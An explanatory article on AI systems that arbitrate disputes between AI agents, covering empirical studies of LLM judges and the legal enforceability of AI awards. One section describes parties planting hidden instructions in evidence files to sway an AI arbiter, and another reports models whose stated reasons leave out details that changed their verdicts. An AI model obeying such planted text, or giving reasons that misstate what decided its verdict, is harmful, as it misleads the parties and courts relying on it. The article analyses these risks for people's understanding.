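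But the rule doesn't guarantee a correct decision. An independent program can prove that the file contains 1,200 duplicates, but that doesn't settle whether the file is clean. RAILS tries to turn the parties' everyday language into precise terms before the work starts, which requires someone to notice that "clean" is ambiguous. If nobody does, the checkers can include AI models that interpret language and, for harder cases, human arbitrators. RAILS can reduce the number of disputes that need judgment and keep weak evidence out of the rest, but an AI judge or a person would still have to decide the hardest part of the retailer's complaint.

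In RAILS, each agent also has a private record of its completed jobs and disputes, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call a Clearing Passport. This record influences how the system handles the agent's later deals. That could protect buyers from unreliable sellers, but a ruling over $4.80 could also make the data company's next hundred sales harder, and the company might care about that far more than about the refund.

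The systems differ most in what a decision can do once someone has made it:

| System | Who decides | Who may appeal | Who holds the money | Meant to be a legal award? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA AI Arbitrator | A human arbitrator, using an AI draft | No appeal on the merits in the published steps; courts can annul a binding award on a few grounds | The parties | Yes, if they choose a binding award |
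| GenLayer and Internet Court | A panel of AI validators | The losing party, to a larger panel | A smart contract | No; GenLayer describes its service as "not a sovereign court" |
| Kotecha's protocol | AI systems, humans or both | Depends on the dispute service | The parties or a smart contract | Yes, if they choose arbitration |
| Stone's protocol | An AI panel up to $1,000, humans above that | Either party, once | An outside payment company, in escrow | It aims to support one but doesn't promise that courts will enforce it |
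| Circle's plan for Arc | AI jurors or arbitrators alongside humans | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| RAILS | Several checkers, whose findings the system combines | Depends on the terms of the job | An escrow or another payment system | No; it produces a payment instruction |

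## How accurate and consistent are AI arbiters?

No company that builds AI arbiters appears to have published an error rate for real disputes. *Roles AI Is and Should Be Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026) cites one paper that found no hallucinations (invented facts) in an AI judge, but that paper, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, came from the people who built the product. Better evidence comes from studies that gave language models legal exams or cases that human judges had already decided. The strongest recent models apply a clear legal doctrine more reliably than judges do, but they are harder to trust when a case depends on a vague word such as "clean". Adding more models to a panel helps much less than one might expect.

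### Two experiments with federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was whether someone who supports an army is guilty of its war crimes only if the support was aimed specifically at those crimes. The experiment varied the precedent, which pointed towards either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant, who had either worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, only the precedent should have affected the decision.

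GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The precedent affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

However, GPT-4o still upheld roughly three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards agreeing with the lower court. The same bias in an AI arbiter would make an appeal less useful if the second panel could see the first panel's ruling.

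Changing the instructions had unexpected effects. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, sympathy still made no difference to its decisions, but the precedent stopped affecting them. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, it followed the precedent more closely than before.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A court had valued a passenger's pain and other non-financial losses from a car accident at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full amount, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In some versions, the case was in a Wyoming court, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it was in South Dakota, where a flexible standard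 applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to mean the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the law that the designers considered correct in all 200 of its runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as a coin would. Posner and Saran also tried seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the doctrine |
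|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than any of theirs in the table.

GPT-4.1's 50% accuracy is more worrying than the judges' 52%. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, possibly because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. The judges' mistakes were scattered, so a party with a good case had some chance of winning before any of them, whereas an AI arbiter with GPT-4.1's pattern of errors would get every Wyoming case wrong.

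### Is a departure from the law always a mistake?

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. South Dakota's standard lists several connections for a judge to weigh, including where the injury happened, and it allows exceptions. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. That may be a reasonable use of the discretion a standard gives judges.

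Some judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it was fair to compensate the passenger fully. The case file described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and the judges applied the cap in 31% of their decisions when the doctrine called for it in 46%. They avoided it more often under the flexible standard than under the fixed rule, as one would expect if they were using their discretion to award full compensation. Many judges dislike such caps, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down.

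The other reason for doubt comes from the war crimes case, where an earlier group of law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges know when following a rule would produce a bad result, and the law depends on their willingness to bend it.

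These arguments don't justify every departure. Wyoming's cap on damages leaves judges nothing to weigh. Yet in the version where the cap limited a sympathetic plaintiff's damages, only about a third of the small group of judges applied it. Some of the others may have confused the states, since Posner and Saran mention judges who misidentified where the plaintiff lived. The comparison with students also assumes that what judges learn on the job improves their decisions, but favoring likeable defendants may not be an improvement.

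For a $40 sale between strangers, a predictable arbiter is probably better than one whose sense of justice neither side can foresee. But a predictable arbiter needs a rule to follow. The retailer's and the data company's agents never defined "clean", so their dispute is more like the South Dakota cases than the Wyoming ones.

### Law or fairness, but no balance

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, on conflicts between legal rules and fairness. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

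A single line of an AI arbiter's instructions could therefore decide a case before either side has argued it. In the Portland hotel example from Stone's draft protocol, an arbiter instructed to apply the contract might award the hotel its full $250, while one instructed to be fair might refund most of the money. A human arbitrator would be more likely to weigh both the contract and fairness.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same for criminal sentences, after comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. Low variation is usually good because parties with similar disputes get similar results.

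Agreement among AI models can also hide disagreement among human experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three models marked the same essays from the Thai bar exam. One essay reached an acceptable conclusion without naming the legal provision that decided the question. The humans gave it 1, 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and a Gemini model gave it 6. The human marks show that experts disagree about how serious the omission was, but someone who saw only the models' marks would think the essay was easy to grade.

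Models may also understand everyday words differently from the people who use them. Chen, a researcher described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*, put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and concluded that the models do not currently interpret legal texts as people do. Posner and Saran review 2024 experiments by Arbel and Hoffman, who tested models on ambiguous contract terms such as "other affiliates" and were more optimistic. If Chen is right, an AI arbiter could interpret "clean" the same way every time and still give it a meaning that neither company had in mind.

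### Judgments that only looked right

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its new members have to pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models this exam under the same time limits as human candidates. Unlike the humans, the models could search legislation and past rulings. The exam's official jury and GPT-4o, which was given the correct legal analysis, both marked the models' written judgments. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

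| Author of the judgment | Mark from the official jury | Mark from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The jury gave all three models zero for their use of legal provisions, but GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional enough to impress even the jury at first, but a closer reading showed that the model had invented a legal problem the case did not contain.

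GPT-4.1 did much better at routine checks. In a separate set of 101 cases, it was about 98% accurate on points such as whether an appellant had filed on time and paid the fee. Ordinary software can already settle many questions of this kind in a dispute between agents, so an arbiter has less need of a model for them.

All of these models are out of date, and current ones might well pass the exam. But GPT-4o's marks still matter for any system in which one model checks another's decision, because a checker that rewards fluent writing will approve well-written decisions that are wrong. A human arbitrator who reviews an AI draft, as happens at the AAA, could make the same error.

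### Would the same case get the same answer twice?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, a model gave its most common verdict on a question in 86% of runs. The two models' most common verdicts agreed on 76% of the questions. Both models have been superseded, and they were grading answers to general questions, not deciding disputes. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, which makes reversals more likely.

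The 86% is an average across two different groups of questions. On 14 of the questions, the models almost always gave the same verdict each time. On the other 15, nearly a quarter of the runs went against the usual verdict. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output cut the average rate of these reversals from about 14% to 3% for one model and 8% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the usual verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

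An experiment closer to arbitration produced worse results. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), as summarised by Posner and Saran, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with randomness turned off. GPT-5 succeeded in the car accident case all 200 times with identical results, which suggests that newer models are more consistent, at least when the case file contains a doctrine to apply.

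The form of the question also affects consistency. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, score answers separately and then compare them head to head. In 23% of the comparisons, its choice conflicted with its scores, for instance because it preferred the answer it had scored lower. A more precise way of calculating the scores reduced this to 15%. An AI arbiter could contradict itself in the same way if it were asked in one prompt who should win the $40 and in another how much each side deserved.

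A platform can prevent many random reversals by running each case several times and taking the most common result. In Yagubyan's tests, the majority result from 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority result from 50. But repeated runs only show what a model usually decides, so they won't correct the result if the model usually misreads the contract.

### Would more jurors help?

GenLayer and some other projects use panels of different models. The argument for this comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each juror is right more often than not, and jurors make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and larger panels are right more often than smaller ones.

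Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time. A panel of five reaches the right result when three, four or all five of its members are right:

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Five independent jurors would therefore reduce the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

Suppose that in 60% of cases all the jurors give the same answer, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. In those cases the panel is no better than one juror. In the remaining 40%, the jurors judge independently, and a panel of unlimited size would always be right. Its overall accuracy would be (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.88.

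| Size of panel | All mistakes independent | One shared answer in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88% |

A panel can even be less accurate than a single model. If each model has only a 40% chance of interpreting "clean" correctly, the majority of a panel of five independent models will be right about 32% of the time. A large enough panel would almost always be wrong.

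*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An arbiter has to make similar judgments when it compares a claim with a contract. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel scored 72.0%, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84% to 78%.

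All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Giving more weight to the better models hardly helped.

Most of Kohli's models are now old, but newer models make the same mistakes as one another at least as often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are from three different companies and have all since had successors. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers, the models picked the better one 92% of the time on average, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

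Both studies use a formula that converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The three models in Hossain and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4.

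If GenLayer's validators had the same correlation of 0.56, a first panel of five would be worth 1.5 independent judges and an appeal panel of 1,500 would be worth 1.8. The appeal would cost 300 times as much and add very little information. The formula measures information and doesn't predict a panel's accuracy, but majority voting didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The majority vote of the three models was right 93% of the time, barely more often than the average model. On a second test, about which of two answers was safer, the average model was right 71% of the time and the majority vote only 68%.

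Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, because their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three Google models. Hossain and colleagues made a panel more independent by mixing leading models with weaker ones. The panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but it was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on the first test because the weaker models made more mistakes. People may be more independent. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the sentences where the nine models were equivalent to 2.2.

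A panel may still be worth having for other reasons, such as making it harder for one operator to rig a result. For accuracy alone, the evidence favours finding the best single model and spending the rest of the money on checking its decisions.

### How could a party manipulate an AI arbiter?

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to influence the result, whereas the parties to a dispute are, and they supply much of what the arbiter reads. The data company's log or product file could contain text that a person would never notice but a model might treat as an instruction to find for the seller. Computer scientists call this prompt injection. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites experiments in which hidden text in scientific papers raised the papers' ratings from AI reviewers.

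*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a partial defence for grant applications, which carry the same risk. The system converts every submission to a standard form, which removes some of the places where applicants can hide text. It also flags suspected attempts at manipulation. An arbiter could do the same with evidence, but researchers are still looking for a reliable defence.

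A party can also influence a model without giving it any instructions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details about a text's source, date or author. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their verdicts in response, but rarely mentioned these details in their stated reasons. Similarly, none of the human judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned the sympathy that apparently influenced them. Written reasons from either models or humans are therefore weak evidence of what decided a case.

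Earlier research reviewed by Karp and colleagues found that model judges tend to favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order in which they see them. The order effect is easier to fix, because an arbiter can consider the dispute twice, once with the buyer's argument first and once with the seller's. If the verdict changes, the order probably decided it, and the case should be referred to a person or decided for whichever side the burden of proof favours.

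Model judges may also favour model-written text, perhaps most of all text from their own model. Yagubyan warns that this could explain some of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, because it wrote one answer in each pair. If this bias also occurs in disputes, a retailer whose agent runs on the arbiter's model would have an advantage over a data company whose agent doesn't. Nobody appears to have measured how large that advantage would be.

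Agents could find such weaknesses by rehearsing against a copy of the arbiter's model, much as they could with the AAA's simulator. Clever presentation sways human arbitrators too, but what impresses one may annoy another. Wording that sways a widely used model could work in thousands of cases before anyone noticed.

### Accuracy on real disputes between agents

The closest test so far, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), gave models controlled access to public information about disputed Polymarket bets that UMA's voters had decided. The models' answers were stable and closely matched the final outcomes. But agreement with UMA's voters doesn't show that the models were right, because a few large token holders have had most of the influence over some votes.

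*DRAssist* (2025) offers a more detailed way to score a model against the actual decisions in a set of disputes. It checks whether the model correctly identified the stronger party, the demands to accept from each side, and the strong arguments. This detail matters because an arbiter in the retailer's case could correctly find that the duplicates broke the agreement and still refund $40 when the right amount was $4.80.

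No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for real disputes between agents. Producing one would require a collection of such disputes, with their agreements, files and logs, and several experts to decide each case independently. Cases where the experts disagreed would need a separate count, because they might have no right answer. The test would also have to include parties trying to win, because an arbiter that does well on neutral summaries might do badly on arguments written to sway it.

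The direction of an arbiter's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose an arbiter decides 100,000 disputes over $40 each and gets 5% of them completely wrong, awarding $200,000 to the wrong parties. If the mistakes favour buyers and sellers equally, a company that often buys and sells will gain from some and lose from others. If they all favour sellers, buyers lose the whole $200,000, but no buyer loses enough in any one case to investigate.

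## Can software lawfully be an arbitrator?

A court asked to enforce an award checks who decided the case and how, but usually not whether the arbitrator reached the right answer. An AI arbiter's awards could therefore be unenforceable even if they were all correct. Some countries accept only human arbitrators. Many arbitration laws don't address whether an arbitrator must be human, and no court appears to have ruled on an award that an AI system made alone with both parties' consent.

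### How an award gets its force

None of this matters much for the $40 in escrow, because the program pays it out anyway. But suppose the duplicates led the retailer's shop to sell stock it didn't have, and the retailer claims $50,000 for refunds and lost customers. The escrow can't cover that, so the retailer needs an award it can enforce in court wherever the data company keeps its money.

The award's authority begins with the companies' agreement to arbitrate, which normally names a seat, the place whose arbitration law governs the case and whose courts can set the award aside. The seat is a legal address, so an arbiter that runs on servers in ten countries can have its seat in Amsterdam if the contract says so. If the contract names no seat, the companies may have to argue about which country's law applies before the arbiter considers the duplicates.

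The last step is enforcement. If the data company's money is in Canada, the retailer takes the award to a Canadian court. Canada and more than 160 other countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, a treaty that requires courts to enforce awards from other countries unless a ground for refusal listed in Article V applies. For awards made in the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 similarly requires a court to confirm the award unless it finds a reason to correct or vacate it. "Vacate" is the American term for "set aside", and Section 10 lists the reasons for doing so.

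A mistake about the facts or the law is not on either list. If the arbiter wrongly decided that "clean" describes only the format of a record, the retailer would normally be stuck with that. It would have to find one of these objections instead:

| Objection | New York Convention | FAA | How an AI award could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement to arbitrate is invalid | Article V(1)(a) | Not in section 10, though courts can consider it | The law governing the agreement doesn't let parties appoint software |
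| A party could not present its case | V(1)(b) | Section 10(a)(3) | The AI uses a definition of "clean" that neither company mentioned |
| The decision goes beyond the dispute the parties submitted | V(1)(c) | 10(a)(4) | The companies ask only about the $40, and the AI also awards damages |
| The tribunal or procedure differs from the one in the agreement | V(1)(d) | 10(a)(4) | A human arbitrator lets an AI decide |
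| A court at the seat has set the award aside | V(1)(e) | Not applicable | The law of the seat requires a human |
| The award offends public policy | V(2)(b) | Not in section 10 | The enforcing country insists on human judgment |
| The arbitrator was biased or corrupt | No separate ground | 10(a)(2) | The AI systematically favours sellers |
| A party won by fraud | No separate ground | 10(a)(1) | The seller hides an instruction to the AI in its product file |

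The second objection is a particular risk with language models, which draw on everything in their training. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* argues that a court may have grounds to refuse to enforce an award if the AI adds arguments or authorities that the parties had no chance to contest. It adds that this would be hard to prove if the tribunal didn't disclose its use of AI.

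### Laws that require a human being

Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person (a human being) to act as an arbitrator. If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration. The code applies this rule to domestic but not international arbitration, so France has no blanket ban on software arbitrators.

The Netherlands has a similar rule in Article 1023 of its arbitration law. Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution, writes in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) that a Dutch court could set aside a machine's decision or treat it as if it didn't exist, and that courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it under Article V(1)(e). If the retailer's contract named Amsterdam as the seat, the retailer could be unable to collect the $50,000 in Canada.

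Other laws leave the question open. In *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, Walters compares the arbitration laws of eleven jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and India, and finds that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. The New York Convention doesn't expressly require an arbitrator to be human.

### Two readings of silence

The narrow reading is that these laws don't mention humans because nobody could imagine any other kind of arbitrator. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* (2025) applies this reading to the US Federal Arbitration Act, using the Supreme Court's method of giving a statute the meaning it had when Congress passed it. Legal and general dictionaries of the time defined an arbitrator as a person. The act lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them" and requires them to sign the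 summons. Its grounds for vacating an award, in Section 10, include human failings such as corruption and misbehaviour. The parties can't avoid this problem by agreement, because the Supreme Court has held that they can't rewrite those grounds. On this reading, they may still obey an AI's decision voluntarily, but a court could not confirm it.

On the broad reading, parties may choose an AI arbitrator if the law doesn't forbid it. *What is an Arbitration?* (Eidenmüller and Varesis, 2020) argues that the concept of arbitration doesn't require human control or even human input, and that the New York Convention could accommodate arbitration run entirely by AI. Ortolani adds that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so there is no worldwide rule that only humans can. But a company has legal personality and an AI system doesn't, which weakens the comparison.

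Each side can also find support in the Convention's wording. The law firm Akin Gump warns in *International Arbitration* (2026) that a losing party could argue that an AI award was not "made by arbitrators", a phrase from Article I(2). But the same sentence also covers awards made by "permanent arbitral bodies", and a supporter of AI arbitration could argue that a standing AI service is one, though the drafters were presumably thinking of institutions staffed by people.

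The narrow reading is stronger for the FAA, since the present Supreme Court gives a lot of weight to dictionaries from the period. Its argument from section 10 is less convincing, because that list shows what Congress was worried about, and being unable to take a bribe doesn't obviously disqualify an arbitrator. Letters Blogatory also concedes that courts sometimes stretch the law to support arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, notes that the act basically tells courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms, but she too questions whether a court would enforce an award made with no human involved.

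Whether an AI arbiter's award can be enforced under the Convention depends largely on the law of the seat and of the country where the winner tries to collect. A cautious company would check both before agreeing to an AI arbiter.

### The award that Quebec annulled

In April 2026 a judge in Montreal set aside an award because the arbitrator had apparently delegated his reasoning to an AI tool. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an award for that reason.

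The Quebec Superior Court set out the facts in its judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a company that provides adult care, signed agreements with a public health authority in August 2019, but the authority sent no clients until July 2022. Osman wanted an estimated C$1,225,000 for the time its beds had been available. The authority refused, and told Osman in November 2021 that it would not change its position.

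The agreement gave Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024, almost three years later. The parties then chose an arbitrator from the ten listed in the agreement. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim because the notice was late, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

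His award relied on five legal sources:

- an article that nobody could find;
- three court decisions that didn't exist, whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases;
- an arbitration award that did not exist either, according to the legal publisher SOQUIJ.

These were the only sources that supported his own reasoning. The award's other citations appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

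Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years Quebec law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court can't annul an award for a legal error, and in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

The second argument was that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, because he had delegated part of the decision to AI. The health authority replied that the use of AI was not one of the grounds for annulment in Quebec's code. The judge agreed, but held that this didn't settle the matter, because the code does allow annulment for a serious breach of the agreed procedure. His reasoning went as follows:

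1. The parties chose this arbitrator, so they were entitled to a decision from him.
2. Writing reasons is part of deciding. People often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, so an arbitrator who hands over the writing loses that check.
3. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. They may use clerks and research assistants, but must remain responsible for the reasons.
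4. Every authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result.
5. The false authorities were central to the award, and checking them might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The breach had therefore probably affected the outcome.

On 22 April 2026 the judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He added that an award could survive if the arbitrator had made minimal use of AI or had used it on a less important issue.

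The last two steps are the most open to doubt. Nobody had direct evidence that the arbitrator used AI, and he could have decided the case himself before asking a chatbot for citations. Checking the sources might not have changed the outcome either, since the judge had cited a real decision that supported the same conclusion. But a party that lost a C$1.2 million claim on the basis of five nonexistent sources has good reason to distrust the result.

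The ruling will also be easier to apply to careless arbitrators than to careful ones. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as hallucinations. An arbitrator who let AI decide the case but replaced its false citations with real ones might never be caught.

The decision doesn't bind courts outside Quebec, but lawyers elsewhere are likely to cite it because the judge's ground closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the Convention.

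### Would the reasoning hold if the parties had chosen the AI?

The first step would then favour the AI. If the retailer and the data company had named an AI system as their arbiter, they would be entitled to its decision, and a human who quietly overruled it would depart from the agreement.

The rule against delegation would still matter, but differently. If the companies had named a particular model and the provider replaced it with a cheaper one, they would no longer be getting the arbiter they had chosen, much as Osman didn't. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, would let AI decide alone only in small trials with structured, low-value disputes. It would require the parties' explicit consent and a frozen configuration, which would prevent such a swap.

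The Quebec judge expected that writing reasons would help a person correct a first answer. In the experiments on irrelevant details, however, models often changed their verdicts because of those details without mentioning them, so writing reasons may help a model less. That would weaken the case for trusting a model's award, though it might not be a ground for refusing to enforce it.

Consent could even leave the loser worse off. Osman won because the false authorities suggested that the arbitrator had delegated his job. If the parties had appointed the AI themselves, the five false authorities would look like ordinary legal errors, which Quebec courts can't review. The loser would need another ground, such as public policy, or an argument that invented sources don't count as reasons.

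In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, all three participants agreed that consent can't remove every risk. Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator, thinks consent can override the grounds in Article V(1) but not public policy, which a court may raise on its own. Federico Ast, who founded Kleros and so has an interest in the answer, thinks courts should respect genuine consent from sophisticated parties but intervene when people couldn't understand what they were accepting. Ortolani notes that mandatory rules, such as those in the EU AI Act, might forbid the arrangement even if the parties agreed to it.

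### The American case that never reached the question

John LaPaglia brought a claim against Valve, which runs the computer game store Steam. He argued that Valve's monopoly had raised the prices he paid. An AAA arbitrator heard his case together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to vacate an award, arguing in part that the arbitrator had "outsourced" his role to AI. The evidence was circumstantial. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced 2,000 pages of transcript, but the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief. Those days included Christmas and New Year, and he was about to leave for the Galápagos. He had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award also contained claims about the games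 industry that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had put in evidence.

LaPaglia's lawyers also relied on ChatGPT's suggestion that AI wrote one of the paragraphs, which is weak evidence because chatbots can't reliably recognise AI-written text. Valve replied that the petition itself misquoted an 1853 case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports.

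The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without considering whether the arbitrator had used AI. The FAA doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear such cases, so LaPaglia needed another basis, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. His claim was too small. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no coverage after the dismissal, and there is no sign of an appeal or a new case in state court.

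LaPaglia might have lost even in the right court. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, notes that American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to vacate an award. Osman's argument might therefore have failed in the United States. The retailer's $50,000 claim also falls below the $75,000 threshold, so it would normally have to go to a state court.

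### Is a human signature enough?

The AAA's AI Arbitrator avoids much of this uncertainty because a human reviews the draft and signs the award. Letters Blogatory, which opposes robot arbitrators, says this arrangement is probably consistent with the FAA. The signature provides less reassurance if the reviewer almost never changes the draft.

Suppose the AI's drafts are wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases and the arbitrators change only 10 drafts. Even if every change corrects a mistake, 40 wrong awards are issued under a human arbitrator's name. But a low rate of changes doesn't prove that the arbitrators are careless, because they would also change few drafts if nearly all of them were right. A better test of whether they really review the drafts would be to put deliberate mistakes into practice drafts and count how many they catch.

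Ast focuses on whether the parties got the process they were promised. If they were promised a human decision and the arbitrator merely signed the AI's draft, a court could refuse enforcement under Article V(1)(d), just as it could if an intern had decided the case. Ortolani compares this to arbitrators relying too heavily on a tribunal's secretary. He expects courts to set a very high threshold and to look at what the arbitrator actually did, which will often be hard to discover because deliberations are secret.

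The parties could also agree openly that the human will only sign. Ortolani compares this to a consent award, in which an arbitrator turns the parties' own settlement into an award. But parties who settle already know the terms, whereas here they would be accepting a result they hadn't seen. The Guadalajara award, which adopted the decision of three Kleros jurors, shows that a court may enforce something similar, though a court that looked more closely might not.

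California is stricter. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces a law signed on 30 September that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. The law should take effect in January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) reports that the AAA opposed the bill unless it was amended. The final version dropped a separate ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but an arbitrator who has AI identify the issues and propose a result may still be delegating part of the decision.

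The new law doesn't specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule, so the loser would still need one of the existing grounds for vacating it. It also doesn't mention parties who appoint an AI directly. While the bill was pending, Horton warned that federal law might override a complete ban, because the Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with the basic features of arbitration. That objection would fail if the Court decided that an "arbitrator" under the FAA has to be human.

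### Treating the decision as a contract

Companies that want an AI's decision without these risks can avoid calling it arbitration. For example, they can use expert determination, which binds the parties by contract, with an AI in place of the expert. Parties already agree to let machines and formulas settle factual points, and no one objects that these aren't natural persons. A weighbridge reading, for instance, can fix the price of a load of grain.

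An even simpler option is to make the AI's answer a condition for releasing the escrow, so that no court has to recognise anything. Lehmann observes in *The New York Convention's Borderline* that some people may therefore consider the debate about the Convention moot. They would be right about the $40 in escrow but not about the $50,000 outside it.

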